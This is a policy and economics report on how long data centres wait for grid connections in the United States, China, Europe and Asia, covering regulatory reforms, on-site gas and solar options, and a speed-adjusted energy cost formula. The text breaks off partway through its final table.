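Much of the queue could be speculative, judging by Dominion's figures. Dominion has 70,000 MW of data centre requests, nearly 20 times the roughly 3,600 MW that data centres in Virginia used in 2024. PJM, which covers a much larger area, forecast only 30,000 MW of data centre growth between 2024 and 2030. Some of Dominion's requests are for after 2030, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

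The usual remedy is to require more money and evidence from applicants at each stage. FERC suggests charging a non-refundable fee and raising requirements, such as financial commitments, as the process advances. It also suggests that applicants disclose any similar requests for the same data centre. ERCOT has proposed a similar disclosure rule for Batch Zero, its new process for studying large loads in groups.

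FERC found that SPP's deposits would discourage speculation, but they are small. The fee and both deposits mentioned above total $310,000. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 million per megawatt of IT power, a 100 MW data centre costs about $3.8 billion, so the $310,000 is less than 0.01% of that. It might deter a landowner with no tenant, but a large technology company could easily pay it at five sites. A guarantee that grows with the number of megawatts would be a stronger deterrent.

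Speculative requests can also inflate the forecasts behind PJM's capacity auctions. State consumer advocates and PJM's market monitor want PJM to postpone its December 2026 auction until it has removed data centres from the forecast. They argue that going ahead threatens reliability and could cost consumers billions unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

### Lines, equipment and opposition

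Removing every speculative request would not create room on a full transmission line. A cooperative told FERC that about 10 GW of load growth in Dominion's area, mostly from data centres, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. That is $1.2 million per megawatt, or roughly 3% of the cost of a data centre. Most operators could afford that, but new lines take years to build.

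The United States is also out of practice at expanding the grid, which Gramlich attributes to about 25 years of little growth in demand. Utilities had little reason to keep large construction teams, nor did manufacturers have much reason to expand their factories. Large transformers are built to order for a particular voltage and site. In recent years buyers have commonly waited two to four years for the largest ones, and waits for high-voltage breakers have also been long.

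New lines also need land. In 2022 and 2023, Dominion received requests to connect two data centres in Chesterfield County, Virginia. Its plan includes about 2.2 miles of line on a new strip of land 100 feet wide, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission. A strip that size covers about 27 acres and often has several owners, any of whom may object to the route.

Opposition to the data centres themselves is growing too, and a faster grid study doesn't help a developer if the county has refused the building. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that local opposition and shortages of skilled workers and equipment threaten even projects backed by large technology companies.

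Utilities can sometimes get more capacity from existing lines. They can replace the wires with ones that carry more current, steer power away from crowded lines, or adjust a line's limit to the weather, since wind and cold air let it carry more. Companies that promote these technologies told FERC that installation often takes one to three years, which is closer to the time needed to build a data centre than to the time needed to build a new line. FERC wants grid operators to consider these technologies in every study for a large load, but doesn't require their use.

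### Whether electricity or delivery is short

Gillett argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but can't get it to them, mainly because of the backlog of data centres and power plants waiting to join the grid. First-come, first-served queues leave valuable projects waiting behind less important ones, and grid connection studies don't account for a project's ability to cover its own needs for short periods.

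A grid has enough power plants to meet demand in the few hours of the year when it is highest, so many of them are idle the rest of the time. A data centre that avoided those hours could use existing plants for most of the year. The old connection queues were designed for a period when demand grew slowly and a typical new customer was much smaller than a data centre.

PJM says supply is short as well. It reports that new load is growing faster than new generating capacity, and forecast that peak demand would rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centres. In January 2026 it lowered the 2030 forecast by less than 1 GW. Its July 2026 capacity auction left a 6.8 GW gap that better queue management alone would not have filled in time.

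Yearly averages also overstate how available idle plants are, because owners usually shut plants and power lines for maintenance in spring and autumn, when demand is lower. Data centres draw nearly the same power all year, which makes it harder to keep the grid reliable in those months, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026).

The two positions partly overlap, because Gillett includes power plants among the projects stuck in the queue. The disagreement is therefore partly about why new supply is late. The country can have enough electricity over a year and still have too few power plants in PJM on the coldest morning in January. That shortage affects a data centre that needs full power at every hour much more than one that can cut its draw for a few dozen hours a year.

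### FERC's decision on large loads

In October 2025 the US Energy Secretary asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads. The proposal generally covered customers above 20 MW, according to FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000*. Under the proposal, studies could take 60 days for customers that agree to cut their electricity use when necessary, and large loads could have to pay the full cost of the upgrades they need.

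FERC chose a different route on 18 June 2026. It opened six separate cases, telling regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose better ones. In the PJM case, it made a preliminary finding that the rules appear unjust and unreasonable, because they contain no clear process for studying service to large loads. It suggested a threshold of 50 MW and asked PJM to address these changes:

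- Grid operators or line owners would accept applications at any time and finish studies within 60 to 90 days.
- Large loads that can limit their use of the grid would have new types of service available.
- Grid operators would publish more about the cost of upgrades, and a standard agreement would reduce the risk that other customers pay for them.
- Large loads would supply forecasts and live data, and the grid operator could disconnect them remotely in an emergency.

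FERC claims authority over the study of transmission service but leaves retail sales and the siting of data centres to the states. It also said the new rules should not disrupt existing commercial agreements, so the rules will mainly help later applicants.

FERC's decision on connecting data centres stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but put grid operators on a "short leash", according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

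PJM (2025) had already warned that a uniform federal process could bring its own costs and delays and disrupt the queue for power plants. It also insisted that local utilities stay involved, because they own and understand the equipment. The law firm White & Case, by contrast, says that separate rules for each region may be inconsistent. It also questions whether FERC's evidence, most of it gathered for a general rule, is strong enough to support findings against particular grid operators.

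PJM's first proposed solution was to connect large loads that had not brought matching new generation, provided it could cut their power before other customers' when supply was short. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

On 16 November PJM filed a broader proposal called Fast Energization. PJM would study power plants and large loads together and cut the projected interconnection time from two years to one, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). The plan would merge parts of the two queues and require applicants to meet stricter financial requirements earlier. A combined study could be more efficient where a new plant is close to a new data centre, since the plant may reduce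 the upgrades the data centre needs.

The transmission policy director of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large electricity customers, argues instead that the combined queue would delay both power plants and customers (Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*). This is plausible, because if a power plant or a customer withdrew, PJM might have to redo the study for the other. PJM's stricter entry requirements are meant to reduce withdrawals, but nobody has tested them on a queue this large.

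Five grid operators have submitted different reforms to FERC for connecting large loads (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). Besides PJM's combined study, the proposals cover flexible loads, customers that bring their own capacity and clearer information about costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

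None of this has shortened waits in PJM yet. PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, which means by mid-March 2027, and the first studies under new rules would come after that. SPP is further ahead. FERC accepted SPP's 90-day study process for large loads in January 2026. In June, it accepted a service that lets these loads use spare grid capacity for up to seven years while they wait for a firm connection. It is too early to tell how much sooner sites will get power under SPP's rules.

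### State rules

FERC's orders don't cover Georgia, which has no regional grid operator, and most of the Texas grid is outside FERC's authority over wholesale power. Developers in those two states depend mainly on state rules. Other states still control much of what happens after the study.

Virginia's State Corporation Commission ordered Dominion to explain how it decides when data centres can connect. Dominion replied that it had to replace an informal process with a formal queue because of the number and size of requests. A formal queue should make waits more predictable, though not necessarily shorter. Microsoft, which plans to expand in the state, has reserved the right to take part in the case.

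In 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which sets rules for new loads of 75 MW or more. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. New sites must also be able to cut their use in a grid emergency, a requirement some data centre companies opposed. Disclosure should remove some duplicate requests within Texas, but it doesn't cover requests in other states, such as Ohio or Georgia.

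Georgia's regulators changed their rules in January 2025 so that Georgia Power can set special terms for new customers above 100 MW, including longer contracts and minimum bills. Like similar tariffs elsewhere, these terms are mainly meant to protect other customers, but developers without a tenant will also be reluctant to sign a long contract.

The clearest early result comes from Ohio, where regulators approved rules in July 2025 that require large new data centres in AEP Ohio's area to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the capacity they request, even if they use less. Technology companies objected that the rules singled out their industry. After the rules took effect, requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. The remaining projects have less competition for space on the lines, but 13 GW is still far more than the existing lines can carry, so many projects will have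 to wait for new lines.

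## Connection times in China, Europe and other regions

No public statistics show how long Chinese data centres wait for a grid connection. The available evidence suggests they wait one or two years where the local grid has spare capacity, and three to five years where the grid company must first plan and build a substation. Waits in Europe's largest data centre hubs are often longer than either.

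### How a Chinese site gets power

A developer in China registers its project with the local planning authority, and officials review its expected energy use, usually at provincial level for a large site. The developer then applies to the grid company, which is State Grid in most of the country and China Southern Grid in five southern provinces. A separate company runs the grid in western Inner Mongolia, which includes Horinger and Ulanqab.

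For connections at 220 kilovolts (kV) or more, 国家电网 (State Grid) makes its provincial companies responsible for surveying the site, reviewing the design, inspecting the finished work and switching on the supply. China's national supply rules require the grid company to agree a supply plan with the customer, taking account of existing grid plans and local conditions. A customer that needs 110 kV or more must design its receiving equipment as a substation, so large data centre companies often build their own, while the grid company strengthens the network that feeds it.

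Before a developer in China applies for a grid connection, government planning has already determined much of the wait. The "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan named eight national hubs, so grid companies can prepare for demand there. *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* (Zhao, Fan and Han, 2026) reports that local power authorities in Guizhou's Gui'an New Area built a 500 kV substation to double the area's grid capacity. It describes a model in which planners look for available power before deciding where to put the computing.

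By June 2025, about 72.6% of China's data centre racks were in the hub provinces, according to Site Selection's *How to Pick Your Hub*. The hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou as well as western areas, so this figure doesn't show that the racks had moved west.

### Documented times for Chinese projects

The table lists projects with known dates. None of them covers the whole period from a developer's request to full power.

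| Project | Period covered | Time |
|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab, first building | Land clearing to operation | 15 months |
| VNET, Ulanqab, first 221 MW of IT power | Land clearing to operation | 20 months |
| Huawei, Wuhu, one building | Construction to full operation | about 18 months |
| Chindata, Lingqiu, 220 kV substation | Construction | 6 months |
| State Grid, Yichun, 220 kV substation | Start of work to first power | 12 months |
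| Data centre in Datong, 220 kV substation | Registration to environmental report | about 19 months |
| China Unicom, Chongqing, 110 kV substation | Registration to environmental review | about 26 months |

Dated records of particular substations are the strongest evidence of connection times. *Chindata Group's Shanxi Lingqiu 220kV power transmission and transformation project sets record* (Dunn, 2023) reports that the company finished a substation at Lingqiu, in Shanxi province, that can supply 360 MW within six months. This was reportedly an industry record, so most take longer. 陈 and 钟 (2026) report that work on the Yichun substation, which serves ordinary customers and came with 23.5 km of 220 kV line, started in June 2025 and that the substation received power in June 2026.

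The last two rows rest partly on registration dates inferred from project codes. A July 2026 environmental report for the Datong substation has a code beginning 2412, which suggests that the developer registered the project in December 2024. The code in the Chongqing filing suggests August 2023, and officials accepted the environmental documents in October 2025. Either developer may have chosen to proceed slowly.

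Satellite timelines are the next best evidence. At Ulanqab, Epoch AI saw land clearing begin in March 2024 and estimates that the first building was running by July 2025. If so, VNET got some power within 15 months of starting work, though it may have applied earlier. Epoch AI based its estimate on the assumption that fitting out took three months after the building looked complete.

Grid engineers' general estimates are less precise but cover more of the process. Wang Zesen of State Grid's research institute in northern Hebei says a computing centre takes about eight months to complete and its supporting substation three to five years, chinapolicy reports in *the AI+ energy action plan*. Zhao and colleagues also give three to five years for planning, approving and building a substation, and 8 to 24 months for a large computing centre.

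Official service limits are the weakest guide to the total wait. Guangdong Grid's published limits are 22 working days for a high-voltage customer with one supply line and 32 for a customer with two. The times for the utility's six steps, from accepting the application to fitting the meter, add up to these totals, so the limits include no time for construction.

These figures are compatible. If a substation takes about a year to build but three to five years in all, planning and approval must take most of the time. The Datong and Chongqing records fit this, since both projects spent more than a year and a half in planning before their environmental reviews. A developer avoids this wait if the substation is already built.

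China's advantage is therefore easy to exaggerate by comparing Chinese construction times with American waits for a grid connection. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) puts construction times at 6 to 12 months in China, 12 to 24 in the United States and up to 30 in Europe. Alibaba can deliver a prefabricated site in Ulanqab in 100 days. The average American wait for a connection is four years, according to figures from the property firm JLL in Lovely's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (2026). That is within the Chinese range for a site that needs a new substation.

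China probably has more sites with existing substations, and it can get equipment sooner. Flowers and Thompson put the wait for transformers in mid-2025 at 48 weeks in China and 143 in the United States. A manager at Shanghai Electric told 环球网, a Chinese news site, in May 2026 that delivery took four to six months in China and 18 to 24 in North America. Onshore wind farms take about two years to develop in China and five in the United States.

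Grid connections in western China are fast partly because lines and substations were built ahead of demand and are partly idle. Yue Hao, an engineer at a State Grid company, told chinapolicy that data centres in the north-west reach only 30% of their planned load by their fifth year. Many of the region's chips are also underused.

### Direct supply from wind and solar farms

New data centres in China's national hubs must get at least 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. One way to do this is a "green power direct connection", a dedicated line from a wind or solar farm to the customer. National rules for projects with a single customer took effect on 30 May 2025, according to Gao, Wang and Li (2026), in *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*, and rules for projects with several customers followed in May 2026. Under the policy described by Dialogue Earth, the customer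 must use at least 60% of the farm's output and get at least 30% of its own electricity from the farm.

Officials had approved 99 such projects across all industries by April 2026, with 34 GW of wind and solar capacity, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai accelerates development of green power direct connection* (2026). The 500 MW solar farm in Zhongwei began supplying data centres directly in February 2026, three months before its formal opening (The Next Web, 2026).

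A direct connection doesn't usually replace the grid. Centrin Data's site in Ulanqab has a 300 MW wind and solar plant with batteries, which opened in July 2025. The plant should supply about 848 million kWh a year, or 40% of the 2.1 billion kWh the site is designed to use. On average, that is 97 MW of supply for 240 MW of demand. The site buys additional renewable power through the market and uses the public grid as a last resort, so it still needs a large grid connection.

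Grid companies have resisted these projects. They recover the cost of their lines by charging for the electricity that flows through them, and a data centre with its own wind farm buys less of it, as experts explain in To Vima (2026). The objection is reasonable if the customer still expects the grid to cover its full demand on a calm night. Customers, meanwhile, complain that they pay standard grid charges even when they mostly use their own power.

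The savings are also disputed. Zhao and colleagues report that the Zhongwei project will cut the price to 0.36 yuan per kWh (about 5 US cents) once its wind farm is complete, 20% below the local average. Wang Yongzhen of the Beijing Institute of Technology says direct connections still cost more per kWh than subsidised grid power. Both claims can be true because subsidised customers pay less than the average.

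### Eastern cities, crowded grids and distance

Developers can't always build near their customers. According to BestHub, Beijing's 2018 rules banned new and expanded data centres in the central districts and allowed only cloud computing sites with a PUE below 1.4 elsewhere in the city. Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (July 2026) described unconfirmed national guidance that would limit which data centres local governments can build.

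Moving data centres away from big cities can shift the strain to smaller grids. Computing accounts for 26.2% of the load on the local grid in Datong, and data centres use nearly 30% of the electricity in Zhangjiakou. Such places have difficulty delivering enough electricity when demand peaks. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026) counts 43 ultra-high-voltage lines in China. These carry power between regions, but a data centre still needs a local substation and lines.

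Distance matters less for Ulanqab than for sites further west. The city is about 350 km from Beijing, and a signal takes roughly 4 milliseconds to make the round trip. Training can tolerate much longer delays, but its data can be hard to move. An executive at a computing company told Zhao and colleagues that sending a full training dataset from east to west over the network could take months, so companies sometimes ship hard drives instead. Long-distance bandwidth can also cost more than the cheaper electricity saves.

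### Why waits are long in Europe

The think tank Ember estimated in 2025 that data centres wait seven to ten years on average for a grid connection in Europe's main hubs (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin). Some wait up to 13 years. The shortage of connections has pushed 63% of new capacity out of these hubs, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. A new high-voltage line takes four to eight years to build in an advanced economy, according to an IEA figure cited by Yew and Wen.

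**Ireland** restricted connections because it was short of both power stations and grid capacity around Dublin. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024. After the energy regulator set stricter criteria in November 2021, the grid operator EirGrid indicated that it would not connect new data centres in the Dublin area before 2028, which meant a wait of at least six years for new applicants.

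The regulator replaced this approach in December 2025. New data centres can now apply for a grid connection if they provide power plants or batteries, on site or nearby, that match the capacity they request. A 100 MW site therefore needs about 100 MW of its own dependable supply, and it may be delayed by the wait for gas turbines instead of the wait for the grid. After a transition of up to six years, new data centres must also cover at least 80% of their yearly use with electricity from new renewable projects in Ireland.

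**The Netherlands** has run short of capacity on both its national and local networks. Nearly 12,000 businesses were waiting for a connection or more capacity in mid-2025, and some expected to wait until the mid-2030s. The government has also banned data centres of 70 MW or more that cover over ten hectares, except in two areas in the north, and Amsterdam is not allowing any new data centres until at least 2030. Network companies can now move projects of public importance, such as hospitals and housing, up the queue. This probably lengthens the wait for data centres, which don't normally qualify.

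In **Frankfurt**, developers have reserved most of the available capacity years ahead, and the city confines new data centres to certain zones. Ember's range of seven to ten years is the best available estimate of the wait. In 2026 the four companies that run Germany's high-voltage grid began replacing their long-standing first-come, first-served process with one that favours projects with land, permits and financing. The change should help serious developers, but it does not expand the grid.

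The **United Kingdom** government has reported waits of more than ten years for a grid connection, according to *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Connection requests from large customers grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. The regulator, Ofgem, counted about 50 GW of data centre projects among them, more than the country's peak demand of roughly 45 GW.

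Britain reordered its connection queue in late 2025 to remove projects that weren't ready. This helped more with power plants than with data centres, because the government's energy plan limits the amount of each type of generation but not demand. A data centre with land and a plausible schedule could stay in the queue even if nobody needed it. In 2026 the government announced further measures against speculative requests, along with priority for strategic projects such as its AI Growth Zones.

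**The Nordic countries** attract developers with cool weather and cheap, low-carbon power, but their grids are small. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* found that planned data centres in Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support, though the IEA doesn't expect all of them to be built. Peak demand is only about 7 GW in Denmark and 15 GW in Finland, so a 1 GW campus would add about 14% to the Danish peak and 7% to the Finnish one.

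Neither country publishes a typical connection time for data centres and, as in Texas, the total capacity requested is a poor guide to how long they wait. Norway's grid companies already check that a project is mature before they reserve capacity for it.

The European Commission proposed faster permits for grid projects in December 2025 and advised countries to stop handling connection requests strictly in order of arrival. The permit rules need approval from governments and the European Parliament, and any new lines would come years later.

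### Malaysia, Singapore and Japan

Malaysia has one of the shortest stated waits. In 2023 the national utility, Tenaga Nasional (TNB), introduced a "green lane" for data centres that was meant to cut the time to supply power from 36 months to 12. The 12-month figure is TNB's own target and applies to sites where the existing grid can take the load. Many of the projects are in Johor, across the border from Singapore.

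In Singapore, government policy limits new data centres. The government stopped approving them in 2019, lifted the pause in 2022, and in 2023 awarded about 80 MW in total to four operators. Developers compete for a fixed allocation, and those that lose do not join a queue. Much of the demand moved to Johor, Malaysia.

Japan's data centres are concentrated around Tokyo and Osaka. Developers in Inzai, a large hub east of Tokyo, have reported waits of up to ten years for new high-voltage connections. Utilities now publish maps of places with spare capacity, and the government wants to plan power lines and data centres together. This resembles the Chinese approach, although Japanese developers can still choose sites without spare capacity and wait for a connection.

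### Moving computing to where power is available

Qu and colleagues ask what would happen if companies built data centres where the grid has room and sent the work there by optical fibre. They start from 12,445 existing clusters of data centres and estimate construction costs in more than 4,000 states and provinces. An hourly model of the world's power systems then chooses where to put the capacity needed by 2030. It covers 149 countries and includes more than 240,000 high-voltage transmission lines. In simplified form, the model minimises:

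**Total cost = yearly construction and running costs + penalty × capacity left without power**

With the penalty, the model connects a data centre even if this adds some cost. Qu and colleagues run the model for 36 scenarios, which combine four IEA projections of data centre growth with nine climate policies.

Construction costs here include the building, cooling and electrical equipment but exclude servers and chips. Qu and colleagues divide the world into nine regions: Europe, North America, Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa, sub-Saharan Africa, West Asia, South and Central Asia, East and South-East Asia, and Oceania. The table gives the largest regional effects they report, converted to millions of dollars per megawatt of IT power.

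| Region | Site supplied by the grid | Site that generates its own power |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | About 0.5 for grid limits and 0.5 for energy costs | About 1.5 for land, after savings from good wind and sun |
| North America | Up to 1.1 for grid limits and 0.4 for unreliable supply | About 1.6 for land |
| West Asia | Up to 0.2 for new fibre links | Up to 1.5 for scarce water |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Up to 0.2 for new fibre links | No large effect reported |
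| North Africa and Latin America | Less than 0.5 for land or water | No large effect reported |

Grid limits cause the largest extra cost for grid-supplied sites in North America. Generating power on site avoids most of that cost but needs far more land, which is expensive in Europe and the United States. Even so, $1.1 million is only about 3% of the full cost of a megawatt of AI data centre capacity, about the same share as the transmission investment in Dominion's area.

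If countries expand their local power systems as planned, 10 to 15% of the world's data centre capacity would still lack a connection in 2030. Moving the work elsewhere would bring more than 95% of that capacity online and avoid 34 to 67 GW of new transmission. Nearly 90% of the relocated capacity would come from the United States and Europe. Canada would receive 46.7% of it in the slow-growth scenario and 29.3% in the fastest-growth scenario, where good sites become scarcer. The Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula would also receive large shares.

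The headline saving of 44 to 47% in construction costs comes from comparing relocated sites with sites that stay put and build their own power plants, which is an expensive alternative. In the slow-growth scenario, relocating cuts the cost from $17.7 million to $9.6 million per megawatt. Adding Epoch AI's $26 million for servers and networking to both figures reduces the saving to about 19%.

Most of the work also has to be able to move. Qu and colleagues assume that 5% must stay close to users and that most of the rest can go anywhere within a delay of 100 milliseconds. Their figures for the speed of fibre, the extra length of real cable routes and 5 milliseconds of processing give the greatest distance:

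**Maximum distance = (100 − 5) ÷ (0.010 × 1.2) ≈ 7,900 km**

That distance is enough to serve London from eastern Canada. With a limit of 50 milliseconds, it falls to 3,750 km, but the share of delayed capacity that remains unconnected rises by only about 3%, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact limit. It depends more on whether governments let the data cross borders, because the model leaves out data security and energy security. The model also sets no explicit limit on fibre network capacity.

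A more serious weakness is that the model ignores grid bottlenecks inside some of the places that receive the data centres. It represents the internal grid in 24 countries and treats every other country, including Canada and the Gulf states, as a single point. Quebec requires government approval for new connections of 5 MW or more, and in 2025 Alberta's grid operator capped new large loads at 1,200 MW for the next few years. The model therefore probably overstates how quickly Canada could take in American data centres.

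The Nordic results have a similar problem. The model does include detailed grids for Denmark and Finland, but the IEA's November finding suggests that developers have already asked for more than those grids can provide. The model relies less on those grids by having more than 60% of new Nordic capacity generate its own power. It defines "delay" as the capacity that the grid can't serve in 2030, so it doesn't estimate how many months a developer would wait in Norway or Canada.

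### Waits by country

These waits start and end at different points, so small differences between countries mean little.

| Country | Typical wait | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, grid has room | 1 to 2 years | Land clearing to operation at sites in Ulanqab, an upper limit on the wait after work begins | Epoch AI |
| China, new substation needed | 3 to 5 years | Planning, approval and construction of the substation | Zhao and colleagues |
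| United States | 4 years on average, up to 7 in Northern Virginia | Request to power | Lovely; Dominion |
| Ireland (Dublin) | At least 6 years under the old policy | Start of the restrictions to the earliest new connection | EirGrid |
| Netherlands | Up to about 10 years | Request to available grid capacity | Dutch network companies |
| Germany (Frankfurt) | 7 to 10 years | Average for Europe's five main hubs | Ember |
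| United Kingdom | More than 10 years in some cases | Reported time in the queue | Qu and colleagues |
| Denmark and Finland | No typical figure | Planned projects far exceed grid capacity | IEA |
| Malaysia | 1 year | Utility's target for sites where the grid has room | TNB |
| Japan (Inzai) | Up to 10 years | Developers' reports for new high-voltage connections | Developers |

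## On-site power, flexible connections and the cost of delay

A thousand H100s rented out at $2.40 an hour each bring in about $21 million a year. If they spend the year training, they use roughly 9,600 MWh at a PUE of 1.2, which costs about $770,000 at 8 cents per kWh. One month's rent pays for more than two years of electricity, so a developer facing a long wait for the grid can afford to pay a lot for power it can get sooner.

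In *How load flexibility buys time for America's data center boom*, the ICF consultants Muthiah and Parmar (2026) write that where electricity is short, developers increasingly have to supply their own power or offer flexibility by agreeing to use less when the grid is under strain. Their own power usually comes from gas turbines, or from solar panels with batteries.

### Gas turbines on site

Gas is the most common choice for on-site power. In the United States, on-site power typically takes one to two years to obtain, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). SpaceXAI's Colossus facility in Tennessee uses about 460 MW of gas turbines. Other developers may struggle to match the company's speed, because it ran turbines at Colossus 1 before it had formal air permits.

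Small turbines and piston engines are still available fairly quickly, though supplies are tightening. Turbines of about 50 MW or more take two to three years or longer to arrive, and the manufacturer GE Vernova says it has sold out through 2028. For a permanent plant, Newkirk and colleagues assume that turbines take 36 months to arrive and that 30% of the 40-month construction has to follow delivery. This adds 12 months, bringing the total to four years.

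Small plants are quicker to get, but their electricity costs more. For eastern Colorado, Newkirk and colleagues estimate a levelised cost of 25 to 30 cents per kWh for a plant of 10 to 20 MW, compared with roughly 10 to 15 cents for the largest plants they model. Differences in fuel prices between states change the cost by 8 to 11 cents per kWh.

Turbines also break down and need maintenance, so the modelled gas plant includes diesel generators that can power the whole site. Real operators often install spare turbines and batteries. Pollution is another obstacle. A gas plant that Google is building for a Texas data centre could emit more carbon dioxide each year than the city of San Francisco.

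Most operators treat on-site gas as a temporary supply until the grid connection is ready. Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s draws 100 MW on average, and on-site gas costs 25 cents per kWh while the grid would charge 8 cents. The gas costs an extra $150 million a year, but the chips could earn $2.1 billion a year in rent. A plant that runs for only two or three years costs more per kWh than one that runs for 25, unless the owner can sell it or keep it as backup. But even if the extra cost were several times higher, the gas would pay for itself if the chips would otherwise earn nothing.

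About 30% of planned US data centres are expected to use on-site power, according to an analysis by the research firm Cleanview that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite.

### Solar panels and batteries

Newkirk and colleagues allow 24 months to build a solar plant with batteries, based on earlier research and interviews with industry experts. The plant's capacity has to be much larger than the data centre's demand, because the panels must also charge the batteries for the night and for cloudy weather. One of their designs, in southern California, supplies 50,000 H100s with a maximum load of 65 MW. It needs 447 MW of panels and 264 MW of batteries. If the batteries can run for four hours at full power, they can supply the site's maximum load for about 16 hours. The panels cover about 1,900 acres, or 7.5 square kilometres.

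The worst run of cloudy days affects the cost of solar power more than average sunshine does. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sunlight over a year, but solar power costs 21 cents per kWh at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California site. Across the country, the cost ranges from 15 cents to $1.10 per kWh.

Using direct current (DC) throughout a solar-powered site also lowers the cost of its electricity. Solar panels, batteries and chips all work with DC, but a conventional solar plant uses inverters to turn it into the alternating current (AC) used by the grid, and the servers then turn it back. An all-DC site avoids the inverters and delivers about 90% of the panels' output to the computers, compared with 83% for AC. In West Texas this cuts the cost from 33 to 27 cents per kWh, which saves $570 million over the life of a site with 100,000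 H100s. The average cost saving across the US is 18%.

Some of the DC safety equipment is not yet on the market, and most electricians and engineers know AC systems much better. A developer could build the AC version instead and still avoid the grid queue.

The modelled plants meet the full load in 99% of hours. Raising this from 90% to 99% is worth about 20 cents per kWh in extra computing and costs less than that in almost every climate. Going from 99% to 99.9% costs more than the extra computing is worth everywhere. These figures assume typical weather. When Newkirk and colleagues redesigned the plants for each real year from 2010 to 2023, the average cost was usually a little higher, by a median of 4.5%, and a few very cloudy years were much more expensive.

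Land is probably the main obstacle. The model assumes that developers can acquire it without delay, but a solar developer told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that permits were the biggest bottleneck because solar takes up so much land. Existing projects are also less ambitious than the modelled ones. Meta's data centre in Mesa, Arizona, draws on a 300 MW group of solar farms and batteries. Even if all 300 MW were panels, at the southern Californian ratio they could run a site of only about 44 MW without the grid.

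### Flexible connections

A flexible connection gives a site power before the grid can guarantee it at every hour. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) offers a temporary service of this kind, known as non-firm, to sites waiting for a firm connection. SPP can cut their supply when the grid is under strain, according to *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service* (Howland, 2026).

Flexible connections have large potential because grids have spare capacity outside their busiest hours. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that the United States and the European Union could accommodate 110 GW of new data centres if they reduced their demand 1% of the time. That is twice the average draw of all the world's data centres in 2025.

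If a site with 100,000 H100s shut down completely for 1% of the year, or 88 hours, it would lose about $21 million in rent, or roughly 2.4 cents for each kWh it uses in a year. Starting a year earlier would earn as much rent as a hundred years of such cuts would lose. The site could lose less by running on batteries, delaying less urgent jobs or moving them to another region. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, which Newkirk and colleagues cite, a cluster of 256 AI chips cut its power use by a quarter for three hours at times of peak demand.

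A total for the United States and European Union is a poor guide to any particular site. A line near the site may be full even when power stations elsewhere have capacity to spare, and a flexible site still needs its own substation and transformers. The number of cuts is also hard to predict, particularly if many flexible sites connect to the same part of the grid. A company that has promised customers uninterrupted service may need batteries or generators anyway.

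| Option | Time to first power | Cost per kWh | Reliability | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas on site | 1 to 2 years for small units, about 4 for large turbines | 25 to 30 cents for small plants, roughly 10 to 15 for the largest | Needs spare units, batteries or diesel backup | Equipment shortages and pollution |
| Solar and batteries with DC wiring | About 2 years | 15 cents to $1.10, 27 cents in West Texas | 99% of hours in a typical year | Land and long cloudy spells |
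| Flexible connection | A 90-day study in SPP, plus any local construction | Grid price, plus about 2.4 cents of lost rent if cut off 1% of the time | Supply can stop at peak times | Unpredictable cuts and full local lines |
| Ordinary grid connection | 2.5 to 5 years in the model | 5.5 cents in Houston, 18.5 in south-eastern California | Firm supply | The wait |

### Adding the wait to the cost of energy

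Levelised cost alone can't show whether expensive power now is better than cheap power later. Newkirk and colleagues therefore add the value of the computing a site loses while it waits. Their main example is a site with 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, here H100s) and a maximum load of about 131 MW. They compare a grid connection, an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup, and solar with batteries in AC and DC versions. Every option has to supply the same chips and cooling at the same reliability. The formula is:

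**Speed-adjusted cost per kWh = (building costs + running costs + value of lost compute) ÷ energy delivered**

**Value of lost compute = number of GPUs × hours before power arrives × $2.40**

The $2.40 is an index price for renting an H100 for an hour in May 2025. Newkirk and colleagues reason that a company should rent out its chips if it can't get at least that much value from using them itself. They add up costs and energy over the life of the project and discount both at 7% a year, so a dollar or a kilowatt-hour counts for less in the fourth year than in the first.

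An H100 with its share of the server and cooling uses about 1 kWh every hour, so each kWh that the site can't use costs it about $2.40 in computing. Putting that value into the formula, with an end date 27 years after the project starts, gives these approximate additions to the cost of energy:

| Wait for power | Added to the cost per kWh |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 43 cents |
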